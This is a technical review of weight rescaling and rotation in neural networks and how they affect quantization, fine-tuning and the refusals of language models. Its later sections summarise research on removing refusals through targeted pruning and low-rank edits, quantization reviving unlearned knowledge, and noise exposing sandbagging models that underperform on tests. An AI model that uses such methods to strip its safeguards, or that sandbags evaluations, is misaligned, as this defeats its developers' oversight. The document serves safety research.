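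Their best recipes gave these accuracies for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K consists of mathematical word problems, and the other two benchmarks test common sense.

| Format | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantized (16-bit) | 78.1 | 80.1 | 85.4 |
| NVFP4 | 75.6 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| MXFP4 | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.6 |
| MXFP4 weights, 6-bit activations | 78.3 | 80.1 | 85.7 |

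Even with the best recipe, MXFP4 quantization lowered mathematics scores by almost six points. No rotation eliminated this loss, but using two more bits for the activations did.

The studies disagree about full rotation. Frumkin and colleagues found that it helped MXFP4 on average, though less than block rotation, whereas both earlier benchmarks found that it hurt under plain rounding. The choice of scale may explain some of the disagreement, since Frumkin and colleagues also tested better rules for choosing it. In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), better scales without rotation reduced the average gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to less than 1%. Part of the benefit of rotation in MXFP4 may therefore come from compensating for badly chosen scales.

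Rotation still helps at lower precision. *SQuAT* (2026) quantized LLaMA-3.2-1B to around 2 bits per weight and then trained it on a billion tokens with the rounding applied. Leaving out the block rotations raised perplexity by 0.42 to 1.65 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. The rotations therefore helped even after training that could have taught the model to compensate for its outliers.

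Jokar found that the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 with 4-bit weights use none of these transforms. Their developers instead quantize weights in small groups, keep sensitive parts at higher precision, and sometimes train with rounding in place. Other developers have released 4-bit models that use AWQ or SpinQuant.

### What remains free

Cross-layer equalization of a ReLU network needs no data or training and adds nothing at run time, so it meets the strict definition of free. So does a random rotation R1 or R2. QuaRot's changes to the weights of Llama-2 70B took five minutes, and GPTQ then took another two hours. The scaling in SmoothQuant and AWQ also merges into the weights, but both methods need sample text to find the outliers.

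Learned rotations need more computation. SpinQuant used 800 text samples, and learning took between 13 minutes for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.5 hours for one with 70 billion. This computation is needed only once. *Activation Denoising* (2026), for example, learns one rotation for each model and bit-width and reuses it in all its experiments.

As with pruning, the benefit also depends on the sample text, because a learned rotation minimizes rounding errors only on text like the sample. Liu and colleagues learned their rotations and measured perplexity on the same dataset, WikiText-2, so their quantized models' accuracy on other tasks is better evidence of the benefit. None of the comparisons in this section measured whether the quantized models still refused dangerous requests, which a later section covers.

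Whether the run-time rotations, R3 and R4, justify their extra computation depends on the precision of the activations. For LLaMA-3 8B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations and cache, average accuracy was 68.6% with R1 and R2 alone and 68.8% with R3 and R4 added. With weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits, adding R3 and R4 raised accuracy from 52.6% to 65.5%. The merged rotations, R1 and R2, are therefore nearly enough when only the weights have 4 bits, but R4 is necessary for 4-bit integer activations.

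On an M1 Pro MacBook, the run-time rotations increased the time per token from 58.9 to 63.9 milliseconds, compared with 177 for the 16-bit model. Block rotations take less computation because each one mixes only 32 numbers. For a 2,048-token prompt on an A800 graphics card, QuaRot added 5.8% to Llama-2 7B's processing time and block rotation added 3.4%. On newer chips that support MXFP4 directly, Egiazarian and colleagues made the overhead negligible by combining the block rotation with the rounding step. Their quantized models ran up to 2.2 times as fast as 16-bit models on an NVIDIA B200 and up to 4 times as fast on an RTX 5090.

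## How equivalent weights respond differently to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights over thousands of steps, whereas pruning and rounding change them once. Each fine-tuning step depends on the gradient at the current weights, and equivalent weights have different gradients. Two models that give identical answers before fine-tuning can therefore learn at different speeds and end up computing different functions.

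### One neuron learns a new target

Suppose the one-neuron network uv has learned to output 1, with loss ½(uv − 1)². At any minimum, the Hessian has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). One eigenvalue is 0, in the direction of neighbouring equivalent weights. The other is u² + v², the top curvature from the sharpness dispute. This larger eigenvalue is 100.01 at u = 0.1, v = 10, and 2 at u = v = 1.

A gradient step with learning rate η subtracts ηrv from u and ηru from v, where r = uv − 1 is the error. Near the minimum, the step multiplies the error by about 1 − η(u² + v²). The error shrinks only if η is below 2/(u² + v²), so the largest stable learning rate is about 0.02 for the first setting and 1 for the second.

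When we fine-tune both networks to output 2 with η = 0.01, the unbalanced network moves from (0.1, 10) to (0.2, 10.001) and reaches the target in one step. The balanced network moves from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01), which outputs 1.02, and needs more than 100 steps to come within 1% of the target. With η = 0.1, the unbalanced network's output overshoots to 11, then swings to −71 and diverges, while the balanced network's output rises to 1.21 and converges smoothly.

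The unbalanced weights are therefore easier to retrain at a small learning rate and easier to damage at a large one. If every neuron has the same curvature, whoever does the fine-tuning can cancel most of this difference by adjusting the learning rate. But if a network contains one neuron of each kind, the unbalanced neuron keeps the learning rate below 0.02, and at that rate each step removes at most 4% of the balanced neuron's error. The condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest nonzero one, measures this problem and is about 50 here. A later section covers methods that deliberately raise curvature to slow harmful fine-tuning.

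### Which optimizers respect which symmetries

Rotating the coordinates does not affect plain gradient descent. If we write the weights as θ = Rφ for a rotation R and train φ, the gradient for φ is Rᵀ∇L. A step then changes θ by −ηRRᵀ∇L, which equals −η∇L, as before. If we stretch the coordinates by a diagonal matrix D, the step becomes −ηD²∇L, so stretching one coordinate by 10 multiplies its learning rate by 100. Rotation also preserves the distribution of isotropic noise, while stretching changes it.

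Adam's steps also depend on how the weights are rotated. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so its first step moves every weight by about η, regardless of the gradient's size. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step has direction (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (2.83, −1.41), and Adam steps along (1, −1). Rotated back, that step has direction (1, 0), so the second weight doesn't move.

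Rescaling affects Adam less than it affects gradient descent, at least at first. With η = 0.01, one Adam step towards the new target changes the output of (0.1, 10) from 1 to 1.10 and that of (1, 1) from 1 to 1.02. The first change is about 5 times as large as the second, compared with 50 times for gradient descent.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, classifies optimizers by whether they respect rotations between two linear maps. An update rule that uses only the current gradient matrix G respects these rotations exactly when the update has the form H(GGᵀ)G for some matrix function H. Rotating G to GQ leaves GGᵀ unchanged, so the update rotates along with the weights. Gradient descent meets this condition, and the matrix-based optimizers Muon and Shampoo meet an extended version that allows for memory of past gradients. Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor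 don't respect these rotations because they treat matrix entries separately. Adam respects only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. None of these optimizers respects the rescaling of individual neurons.

Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started with identical outputs, but one had randomly rotated queries and keys. Under gradient descent, they stayed as close as two copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%.

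The two may still have learned equally well. In a similar test on low-rank adapters trained on text, the two Adam runs reached losses within 0.0008 of each other. The difference may also matter less in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. When two text models were trained from scratch with Adam, starting from rotated copies of the same weights, averaging their weights raised the loss by 0.052, even after realignment. Doing the same with models fine-tuned from GPT-2-small did not raise the loss.

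Rotating all of a transformer's weights at once has a bigger effect. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations, and that performance fell further when the rotations mixed more of the weights. ResNet, an image network, was barely affected. The usual coordinates for training transformers therefore seem to suit Adam. But a fine-tuner doesn't have to keep coordinates that suit Adam poorly, since *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) describes a reparameterization that makes adaptive optimizers equivariant to rotations of the data.

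The effect of freezing some weights during fine-tuning also depends on the basis. With two weights w₁ and w₂, freezing the first leaves only w₂ free. After a 45-degree rotation, freezing the first coordinate fixes the sum w₁ + w₂ and leaves the difference free, so fine-tuning can reach different functions. Rescaling has less effect. If u is frozen in v·ReLU(ux), v can still take any value, so fine-tuning can reach the same functions at every scale. But a rule that freezes weights based on their size may choose different ones after rescaling. A later section covers WSR-Tune, a safety method that makes use of the choice of basis.

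### Training that ignores or chooses the scale

Researchers first tried to remove the dependence on scale altogether. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, divide each weight's gradient by a number g. To compute g, they take every path through the weight, multiply the other weights on that path, and add up the squares of these products. In the one-neuron network, g is v² for u and u² for v, so the updates become

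u → u − ηr/v and v → v − ηr/u.

Both weights now change by the same percentage, and that percentage depends only on the output. With η = 0.1 and a target of 2, (0.1, 10) moves to (0.11, 11) and (1, 1) moves to (1.1, 1.1), so both pairs output 1.21.

Neyshabur and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons on four image datasets. In some runs, they first rescaled randomly chosen neurons by large factors. Gradient descent and AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, then often had errors too large to fit on the plots, while Path-SGD's results didn't change. Path-SGD often learned faster even from balanced weights, although plain gradient descent had a slightly lower test error on one dataset, CIFAR-100. Path-SGD's extra computation per step is about the same as processing one more training example.

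Symmetry teleportation, developed in the early 2020s, keeps the ordinary optimizer but moves the network to better equivalent weights between steps. It is hard to decide which equivalent weights are better. Equi-normalization, for example, minimizes a norm of the weights, but that norm is only loosely related to how well a network trains.

*Path-conditioned training* (ICML 2026) derives a criterion for choosing a rescaling from the path products Φ. When the weights follow gradient flow, the path products change at the rate −P∇ℓ(Φ), where P is the path kernel and ℓ is the loss as a function of the path products. If P were the identity matrix, training would follow the steepest descent in the path products, which is the same route for all equivalent weights. The method therefore rescales the weights to bring P as close as possible to a multiple of the identity.

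P is far too big to compute, since ResNet-18 has about 10⁵³ paths. But a smaller matrix, with one row per weight, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. With a suitable measure of distance, the algorithm needs only its diagonal, whose entries are Path-SGD's numbers g when the network has no biases. For p weights, the criterion is to minimize

p·log(Σᵢ gᵢ) − Σᵢ log gᵢ.

This criterion is smallest when all the gᵢ are equal. For (0.1, 10), the two values are 100 and 0.01, and the criterion is 9.2. For (1, 1), both values are 1, and the criterion falls to its minimum of 1.4. In a larger network, one backward pass gives the gᵢ. The algorithm then goes through the neurons and solves a quadratic equation to find the best scale for each. It usually converges in fewer than ten rounds. As in synaptic balancing, the problem is convex.

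The experiments rescaled each network only once, before training. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent reached 99% training accuracy up to 1.5 times faster, measured in epochs (passes through the data). The gain was largest with three hidden layers and smaller in deeper networks. A convolutional network's best test accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, while equi-normalization gave no improvement. The rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one epoch.

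All the methods in this comparison used the same learning rate, and the advantage shrank as that rate increased. Some of the speedup may therefore come from rescaling acting like a larger learning rate, as it did in the one-neuron example. The experiments also started from random weights, so they don't show how much a good rescaling would affect the fine-tuning of a trained model. The paper leaves Adam and transformers to future work.

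### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method behind the adapters in the first section, freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices B and A, so that the model uses W₀ + BA. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For any invertible 8-by-8 matrix G,

BA = (BG⁻¹)(GA),

as with any two consecutive linear maps. If ∇ is the gradient for the full matrix, a small gradient step on the two factors changes their product by about

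−η(∇AᵀA + BBᵀ∇).

Replacing the factors B and A with BG⁻¹ and GA changes AᵀA to AᵀGᵀGA and BBᵀ to B(GᵀG)⁻¹Bᵀ. A rotation changes neither term because GᵀG is the identity, but a stretch makes one term larger and the other smaller.

Standard LoRA starts out very unbalanced because it sets B to zero, so that the adapter has no effect at first, and gives A small random values. Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025) point out in *RefLoRA* that A's gradient is then zero on the first step, because B multiplies it. Only B changes on that step, and it stays much smaller than A early in training. A learning rate that suits one factor may be too high or too low for the other.

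In *Balanced LoRA*, Castin, Nadjahi and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of this imbalance for a single linear layer with a squared loss. At the best fit, the top curvature is σ₁(A)² + σ₁(B)², where σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value. This is the matrix version of u² + v². They prove that the condition number is smallest when the factors are balanced, meaning BᵀB = AAᵀ. Suppose the adapter has to learn a rank-2 change with singular values 10 and 1. With balanced factors, the condition number is 20. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 raises it to about 100,000. For deep nonlinear networks, they prove only that balance minimizes an upper bound on the condition number, and only when the network fits its data exactly.

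BaLoRA rebalances the LoRA factors B and A after every optimizer step without changing their product BA. On five instruction datasets, it lowered the test loss of Qwen-2.5-3B by at most 0.002 compared with standard LoRA. It lowered the training loss on a mathematics dataset more, from 1.035 to 1.026 at rank 8 and from 1.030 to 1.014 at rank 128. RefLoRA also balances the factors, and Zhang and colleagues report larger gains in accuracy. On eight commonsense tasks, LLaMA-7B averaged 78.9% with RefLoRA and 76.2% with LoRA. In a separate speed test, RefLoRA ran at 88.5% of LoRA's speed.

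Other optimizers make the update independent of the factorization. For example, *AltLoRA* (2025) and *LoRA-Muon* (2026) use projections onto the space spanned by each factor, and G doesn't change that space.

A more careful comparison by Ding, Zazo and Hensman (2026), *Rotated Manifold Optimization for Low-Rank Adaptation*, found little benefit from invariance alone. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and raised it gradually at the start of training, which helped Adam. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 100,000 mathematics examples. The next table gives the validation loss for both models and the larger one's accuracy on GSM8K. RoM, their own method, trains the product BA directly.

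| Optimizer | Designed for the full adapter symmetry | Loss, 3B model | Loss, 8B model | GSM8K, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoM | Yes | 0.1827 | 0.1576 | 77.7% |
| Adam | No | 0.1841 | 0.1587 | 77.2% |
| Muon | No | 0.1854 | 0.1595 | 77.3% |
| Riemannion | Yes | 0.1858 | 0.1599 | 76.9% |
| LoRA-RITE | Yes | 0.1872 | 0.1605 | 76.6% |
| BaLoRA | Yes | 0.1903 | 0.1619 | 76.1% |

Ordinary Adam beat every symmetry-aware method except RoM, and the differences in accuracy were about as large as the variation between runs. A stripped-down version of RoM that still trained BA directly did substantially worse, so RoM's advantage doesn't come from invariance alone. RoM had a clearer lead in reinforcement learning, where Qwen2.5-3B solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems before training, 62.9% after training with Adam and 64.9% with RoM.

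The symmetry-aware optimizers tended to lose less performance when Ding and colleagues halved or doubled the learning rate, so they are probably most useful to people who can't tune it.

The person doing the fine-tuning chooses the adapter's factors, so a developer can't use this symmetry to protect a released model. The developer does control the scale of the frozen weights. If an adapter adds 0.01 to the incoming weight of a neuron with incoming weight u = 0.1 and outgoing weight v = 10, the output rises by 0.1. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the same change raises the output by only 0.001. An attacker can compensate with a larger learning rate, or rescale the neuron first.

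### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Models can also respond very differently to fine-tuning when no one has rescaled their weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions, and overall it fell to the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. They call this decline catastrophic overtraining, and did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up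 to 3 trillion tokens.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single training run, so they also differed in their learning rate at the time of saving. To remove this confounder, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights. For a given amount of noise, the damage to text prediction grew steadily with the length of pretraining. Eventually the damage grew faster than the model improved, so further pretraining made the model worse once noise was added.

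Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. A lower rate reduced the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task. Even with the best learning rate for each new task, pretraining a model for longer eventually made it worse at predicting ordinary web text after fine-tuning on mathematics, code and two classification tasks.

Later work suggests that both the pretraining recipe and the fine-tuning method matter. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to a rise in sharpness as the learning rate decays during pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that, in models with 60 million parameters, both a higher peak learning rate and an optimizer that penalizes sharpness reduced curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution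 Shift* (2026) used a gradual switch from pretraining to fine-tuning. With this method, the best result on one instruction dataset came from OLMo-1B's final checkpoint, which was supposedly the most overtrained.

### Could rescaling remove the fragility?

Springer and colleagues set the size of the noise from the spread of each weight at initialization, so every checkpoint of a given model received the same absolute noise. Rescaling the weights can reduce the effect of such noise. Longer pretraining might therefore have left the weights at scales that make the model more sensitive to it, which a developer could correct without changing the model's outputs. Alternatively, the functions that these models learn late in pretraining might be fragile at any scale.

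Their theory offers some evidence. They analyze a two-layer linear network W₁W₂ that learns a d-by-d matrix one singular value at a time, from largest to smallest. With noise of variance γ² on every weight, learning a further singular value σ changes the expected loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ)σ.

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of a better fit. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning anything smaller than 0.5 makes the noisy network worse.

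We can infer that rescaling wouldn't help in the linear model. The damage from noise is proportional to ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖², apart from a constant. Among equivalent pairs, this sum is smallest when the two layers are balanced, where it equals twice the sum of the singular values of W₁W₂. Gradient flow from small initial weights already keeps the layers nearly balanced, because it conserves their imbalance. The remaining sensitivity depends only on the function, so inserting an invertible matrix between the layers can't remove it.

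It is less certain how much rescaling would help real language models, though it would probably remove only part of their fragility. Adam doesn't conserve the imbalance, and transformers have many scales that can drift, so scale may contribute to the problem. But tuning the learning rate should compensate for an overall change of scale, and it didn't always prevent the damage.

Two experiments could settle this. The first would repeat the noise test with relative noise, whose effect rescaling can't change. If models with longer pretraining are still more fragile, bad scales can't be the whole explanation. The second would rescale a late checkpoint to minimize its sensitivity to absolute noise, then fine-tune both it and the original, each at its best learning rate. If the rescaled copy learns the new task equally well and keeps more of its earlier abilities, part of the fragility came from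 the choice among equivalent weights.

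## Safety behaviour under noise, pruning and quantization

A compressed model can keep nearly all of its benchmark accuracy and still stop refusing dangerous requests. Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. As earlier sections showed, rescaling and rotation can both reduce rounding errors, but only rescaling can reduce the effect of absolute noise in the weights. Neither helps against random noise that grows in proportion to the activations.

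### Random noise in the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models along random directions and tested the altered copies on 80 harmful requests. The models refused about as reliably as before within a region around the original weights, which Peng and colleagues call a safety basin. Beyond that region, refusals disappeared almost at once. General ability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually with distance, so small amounts of noise reduced it before they noticeably affected refusals.

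The basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stayed safe when its weights were moved a long way along the line between their values before and after safety training, but quickly became unsafe when they were moved in harmful directions perpendicular to that line. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction has almost no overlap with any given harmful one, so tests with random noise are weak evidence of how a model will respond to deliberate changes.

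Peng and colleagues scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Enlarging one layer and shrinking the next would therefore scale the noise by the same factors and leave the basin as wide as before. Balancing individual neurons could still widen the basin, because every weight within a layer received noise of the same typical size.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, compared weight noise, activation noise and rounding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They set the strength of the weight noise, σ, as an absolute value and that of the activation noise as a percentage of the activations' standard deviation. The table shows the results for the Llama model. Its last two columns give the attack success rate on requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, according to two classifiers.

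| Disturbance | Perplexity | Accuracy on 11 tasks (%) | HarmBench classifier (%) | Llama Guard 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.43 | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.75 | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 |
| Activation noise, 8% | 12.32 | 60.6 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Activation noise, 10% | 15.90 | 56.9 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 9.03 | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
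| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.86 | 56.0 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity less than the mildest weight noise did, yet it nearly doubled the attack success rate as measured by the HarmBench classifier. One disturbance can therefore weaken refusals more than another, even if it damages text prediction less. But on Qwen2-7B, rounding to 4 bits slightly lowered the attack success rate, from 29.7% to 27.7%.

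The measured attack success rate also depends on how researchers detect refusals. With 4-bit weights and activations, Qwen2-7B's perplexity rose to 3,232, which means its output was nonsense. Its attack success rate was 100% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but zero when measured with the HarmBench classifier. Peng and colleagues also searched for refusal phrases, but they report that their models still wrote fluently when attack success was high.

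Noise can also remove trained-in behaviour other than refusals. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) studied models that had been instructed or trained to do badly on tests. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights could considerably improve their scores, so in those cases the models had kept the ability to do better.

### Pruning

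Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama2-7B-chat for weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They scored each weight by the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally.

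A low-rank edit separated refusals from performance on ordinary tasks even more cleanly. Wei and colleagues found the directions in each layer's output that mattered most for refusals, then removed the parts that didn't overlap with directions important for ordinary tasks. One such edit raised the attack success rate to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 58%.

Ordinary pruning doesn't target these weights. When Wei and colleagues removed 10% of the weights at random, safety declined noticeably, but accuracy also fell below 50%. Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores slightly improved the model's resistance to two types of attack. The effect of ordinary pruning on refusals therefore depends on which weights the method removes. A method that scores weights on encyclopedia text isn't designed to keep the ones that matter for refusals.

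Rescaling can't hide the safety-critical weights from this kind of search, because it doesn't change the product of a weight and its gradient.

### Rounding the weights

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six models with less compressed versions. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, text quality improved or fell by less than two percentage points, but the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, and the refusal rate fell most in a GPTQ copy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. By contrast, Q4_K_M, a popular llama.cpp format of about 4 to 5 bits, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, according to the language model that judged the replies.

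Accuracy is also an unreliable warning that a model's safety behaviour has weakened. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and on harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy better than the other four models, but its refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%.

These changes could come from the particular pattern of rounding errors, or any disturbance of the same size might cause them. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the forced-start test, the model had to continue a reply whose first eight tokens already complied with a harmful request. In the free-start test, it received a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusals, and wrote the whole reply itself.

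Two models changed significantly at 4 bits, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B more often continued harmful replies that it was forced to start, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks. The 4-bit Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

Kaya then added altered versions of the rounding error to the full-precision weights. The mirrored version reverses the sign of every error, and the random versions shuffle the errors or replace them with Gaussian noise of the same size. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

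| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Single random errors changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with no consistent direction. The real error's effect was roughly proportional to its size. At half strength, it lowered compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed the model's predictions of ordinary text.

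Most of these results fit a simple approximation in which a small error E in the weights changes the compliance rate by about g·E, where g is the gradient of that rate with respect to the weights. Under this approximation, reversing the sign of E reverses the change, halving E halves it, and random errors cause no change on average. Rotating the weights before rounding produces a different error, which could raise or lower the refusal rate even if the new error is smaller. Anyone who rotates a model before quantizing it therefore has to measure refusals again.

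Kaya's 8-bit copies also show that many replies are close to the line between refusing and complying. In the forced-start test, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of requests, depending on the model, even though the overall rates stayed almost the same.

### Rounding the keys and values

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only the attention keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens, leaving the weights unchanged. Across eleven models, they counted the requests that each model refused at full precision but answered after rounding.

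Quantization often weakens a model's refusals before its general ability, but not always. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at 4 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals, although its perplexity reached 31. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, where its text prediction also collapsed.

Ordinary serving software can also reduce refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, one 8-bit floating-point format removed 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals. Another 8-bit format, which is more precise but has a smaller range, removed 7.1%.

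Xu and colleagues explain the early failures by the small number of directions in activation space that control refusals. Perplexity depends on the whole space. If the refusal directions carry only a fraction α of the average signal per dimension, and the noise is the same everywhere, then their signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR(refusal) = α · SNR(whole space).

If α = 0.01, noise that is harmless on average would be 100 times larger relative to the refusal signal. Xu and colleagues infer values of α from 0.001 to 0.01 based on how soon refusals fail.

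Outliers can make this worse when channels share a scale. Suppose the largest channel has a range of 100 and a channel that matters for refusals has a range of 10. A shared 4-bit grid then has steps of about 6.7, so the refusal channel covers only 1.5 steps. Giving it its own scale reduces its squared rounding error by 1 − (10/100)², or 99%. But if the refusal channel is itself the outlier, a separate scale doesn't reduce its error.

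Xu and colleagues tested this on each model's most sensitive layer. Separate scales prevented more than 70% of the lost refusals in models such as Gemma-2 and DeepSeek, but only 30% to 70% in Llama, Phi, Qwen and Yi. A developer could also use an exact weight symmetry to shrink the value channels with large ranges and enlarge the matching weights in the output matrix. This should give some of the same benefit for the values without storing extra scales.

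### Removed knowledge that comes back

Quantization can undo unlearning, a form of safety training that removes knowledge instead of teaching refusals. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that retained 13% of its original knowledge of a set of books after unlearning, but about 89% once it was quantized. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that quantization rounded the original and unlearned weights to nearly the same values.

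According to *QUAIL* (2026), rounding the weights erases unlearning when the unlearning moved most of them by less than half a rounding step. That condition is probably too broad. If weights lie at random positions between the rounding levels, a shift of 40% of a step changes about 40% of the rounded weights, while a shift of 1% changes about 1%. Rounding should therefore erase unlearning most reliably when the shifts are far smaller than a step.

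Several later experiments found no such recovery, so the problem depends on the unlearning method. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered a Yi-6B model's score on the removed material from 78.9 to 0, and the knowledge didn't return after rounding to 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, although 4-bit rounding reduced general ability somewhat. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also kept memorization of news and book text low after 4-bit rounding.

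Rescaling a neuron wouldn't help if its incoming weights have their own quantization scale, because they would still round to the same integers. A rotation might help, because it can make the rounding step smaller by spreading out large weights without changing the total size of the unlearning shift. More of the shift should then survive rounding. There doesn't appear to be a published test of this idea.

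### Safety scores after rotation

No published experiment appears to have balanced or rescaled a safety-trained model, added noise to its weights, and then counted refusals. The closest evidence comes from quantization methods that rotate or rescale a model before rounding it.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports SafetyBench scores for chat models whose weights and activations were rounded to 4 bits. SafetyBench is a set of questions about safety, so it measures whether a model recognizes harm, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Each cell below gives average accuracy on 11 general tasks, then the SafetyBench score, both in percent. OSTQuant learns both rotations and scales, and CAQ is the paper's own version of it.

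| Method | LLaMA3.1-8B | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 68.0 / 62.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 | 68.7 / 69.4 |
| GPTQ alone | 36.5 / 36.6 | 32.6 / 35.7 | 29.9 / 36.9 |
| QuaRot | 63.0 / 54.8 | 58.4 / 47.1 | 65.7 / 65.2 |
| SpinQuant | 64.6 / 54.9 | 58.6 / 48.2 | 65.9 / 65.6 |
| OSTQuant | 65.3 / 57.5 | 60.2 / 48.9 | 67.0 / 66.5 |
| CAQ | 65.5 / 60.1 | 59.1 / 49.7 | 66.4 / 66.8 |

SpinQuant chooses rotations without regard to safety, but it recovered most of the safety score that GPTQ alone had lost. On LLaMA2-7B, it recovered about 87% of the loss in both general accuracy and safety score. On LLaMA3.1-8B, it recovered 89% of the lost general accuracy but only 70% of the lost safety score.

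Wee and colleagues also measured the attack success rate of the quantized Qwen2-7B models on AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests. CAQ did best on both AdvBench and SafetyBench.

### General and selective protection

An equivalent setting of the weights that makes a model less sensitive overall should usually protect refusals, because refusals depend on many of the same weights as its other behaviour. But this isn't guaranteed, since the best scale for a neuron depends on its inputs, and harmful requests may activate it differently from ordinary text.

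As an earlier section showed for a single ReLU neuron under absolute weight noise, if we multiply the incoming weights by a and divide the outgoing weights by a, one part of the squared output error shrinks by a factor of a² and the other grows by the same factor. Suppose the two parts are 4 and 4 on ordinary text, and 1 and 16 on harmful requests.

| Factor a | Error on ordinary text | Error on harmful requests |
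|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.4 | 144.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 8 |

If training left the neuron at a = 3, choosing the best scale for ordinary text would reduce the error on harmful requests by a factor of more than eight, but if training left it at a = 0.5, the same choice would double that error. Choosing the best scale for harmful requests would protect refusals best, but would protect ordinary behaviour less well. A developer could compromise by weighting the two errors.

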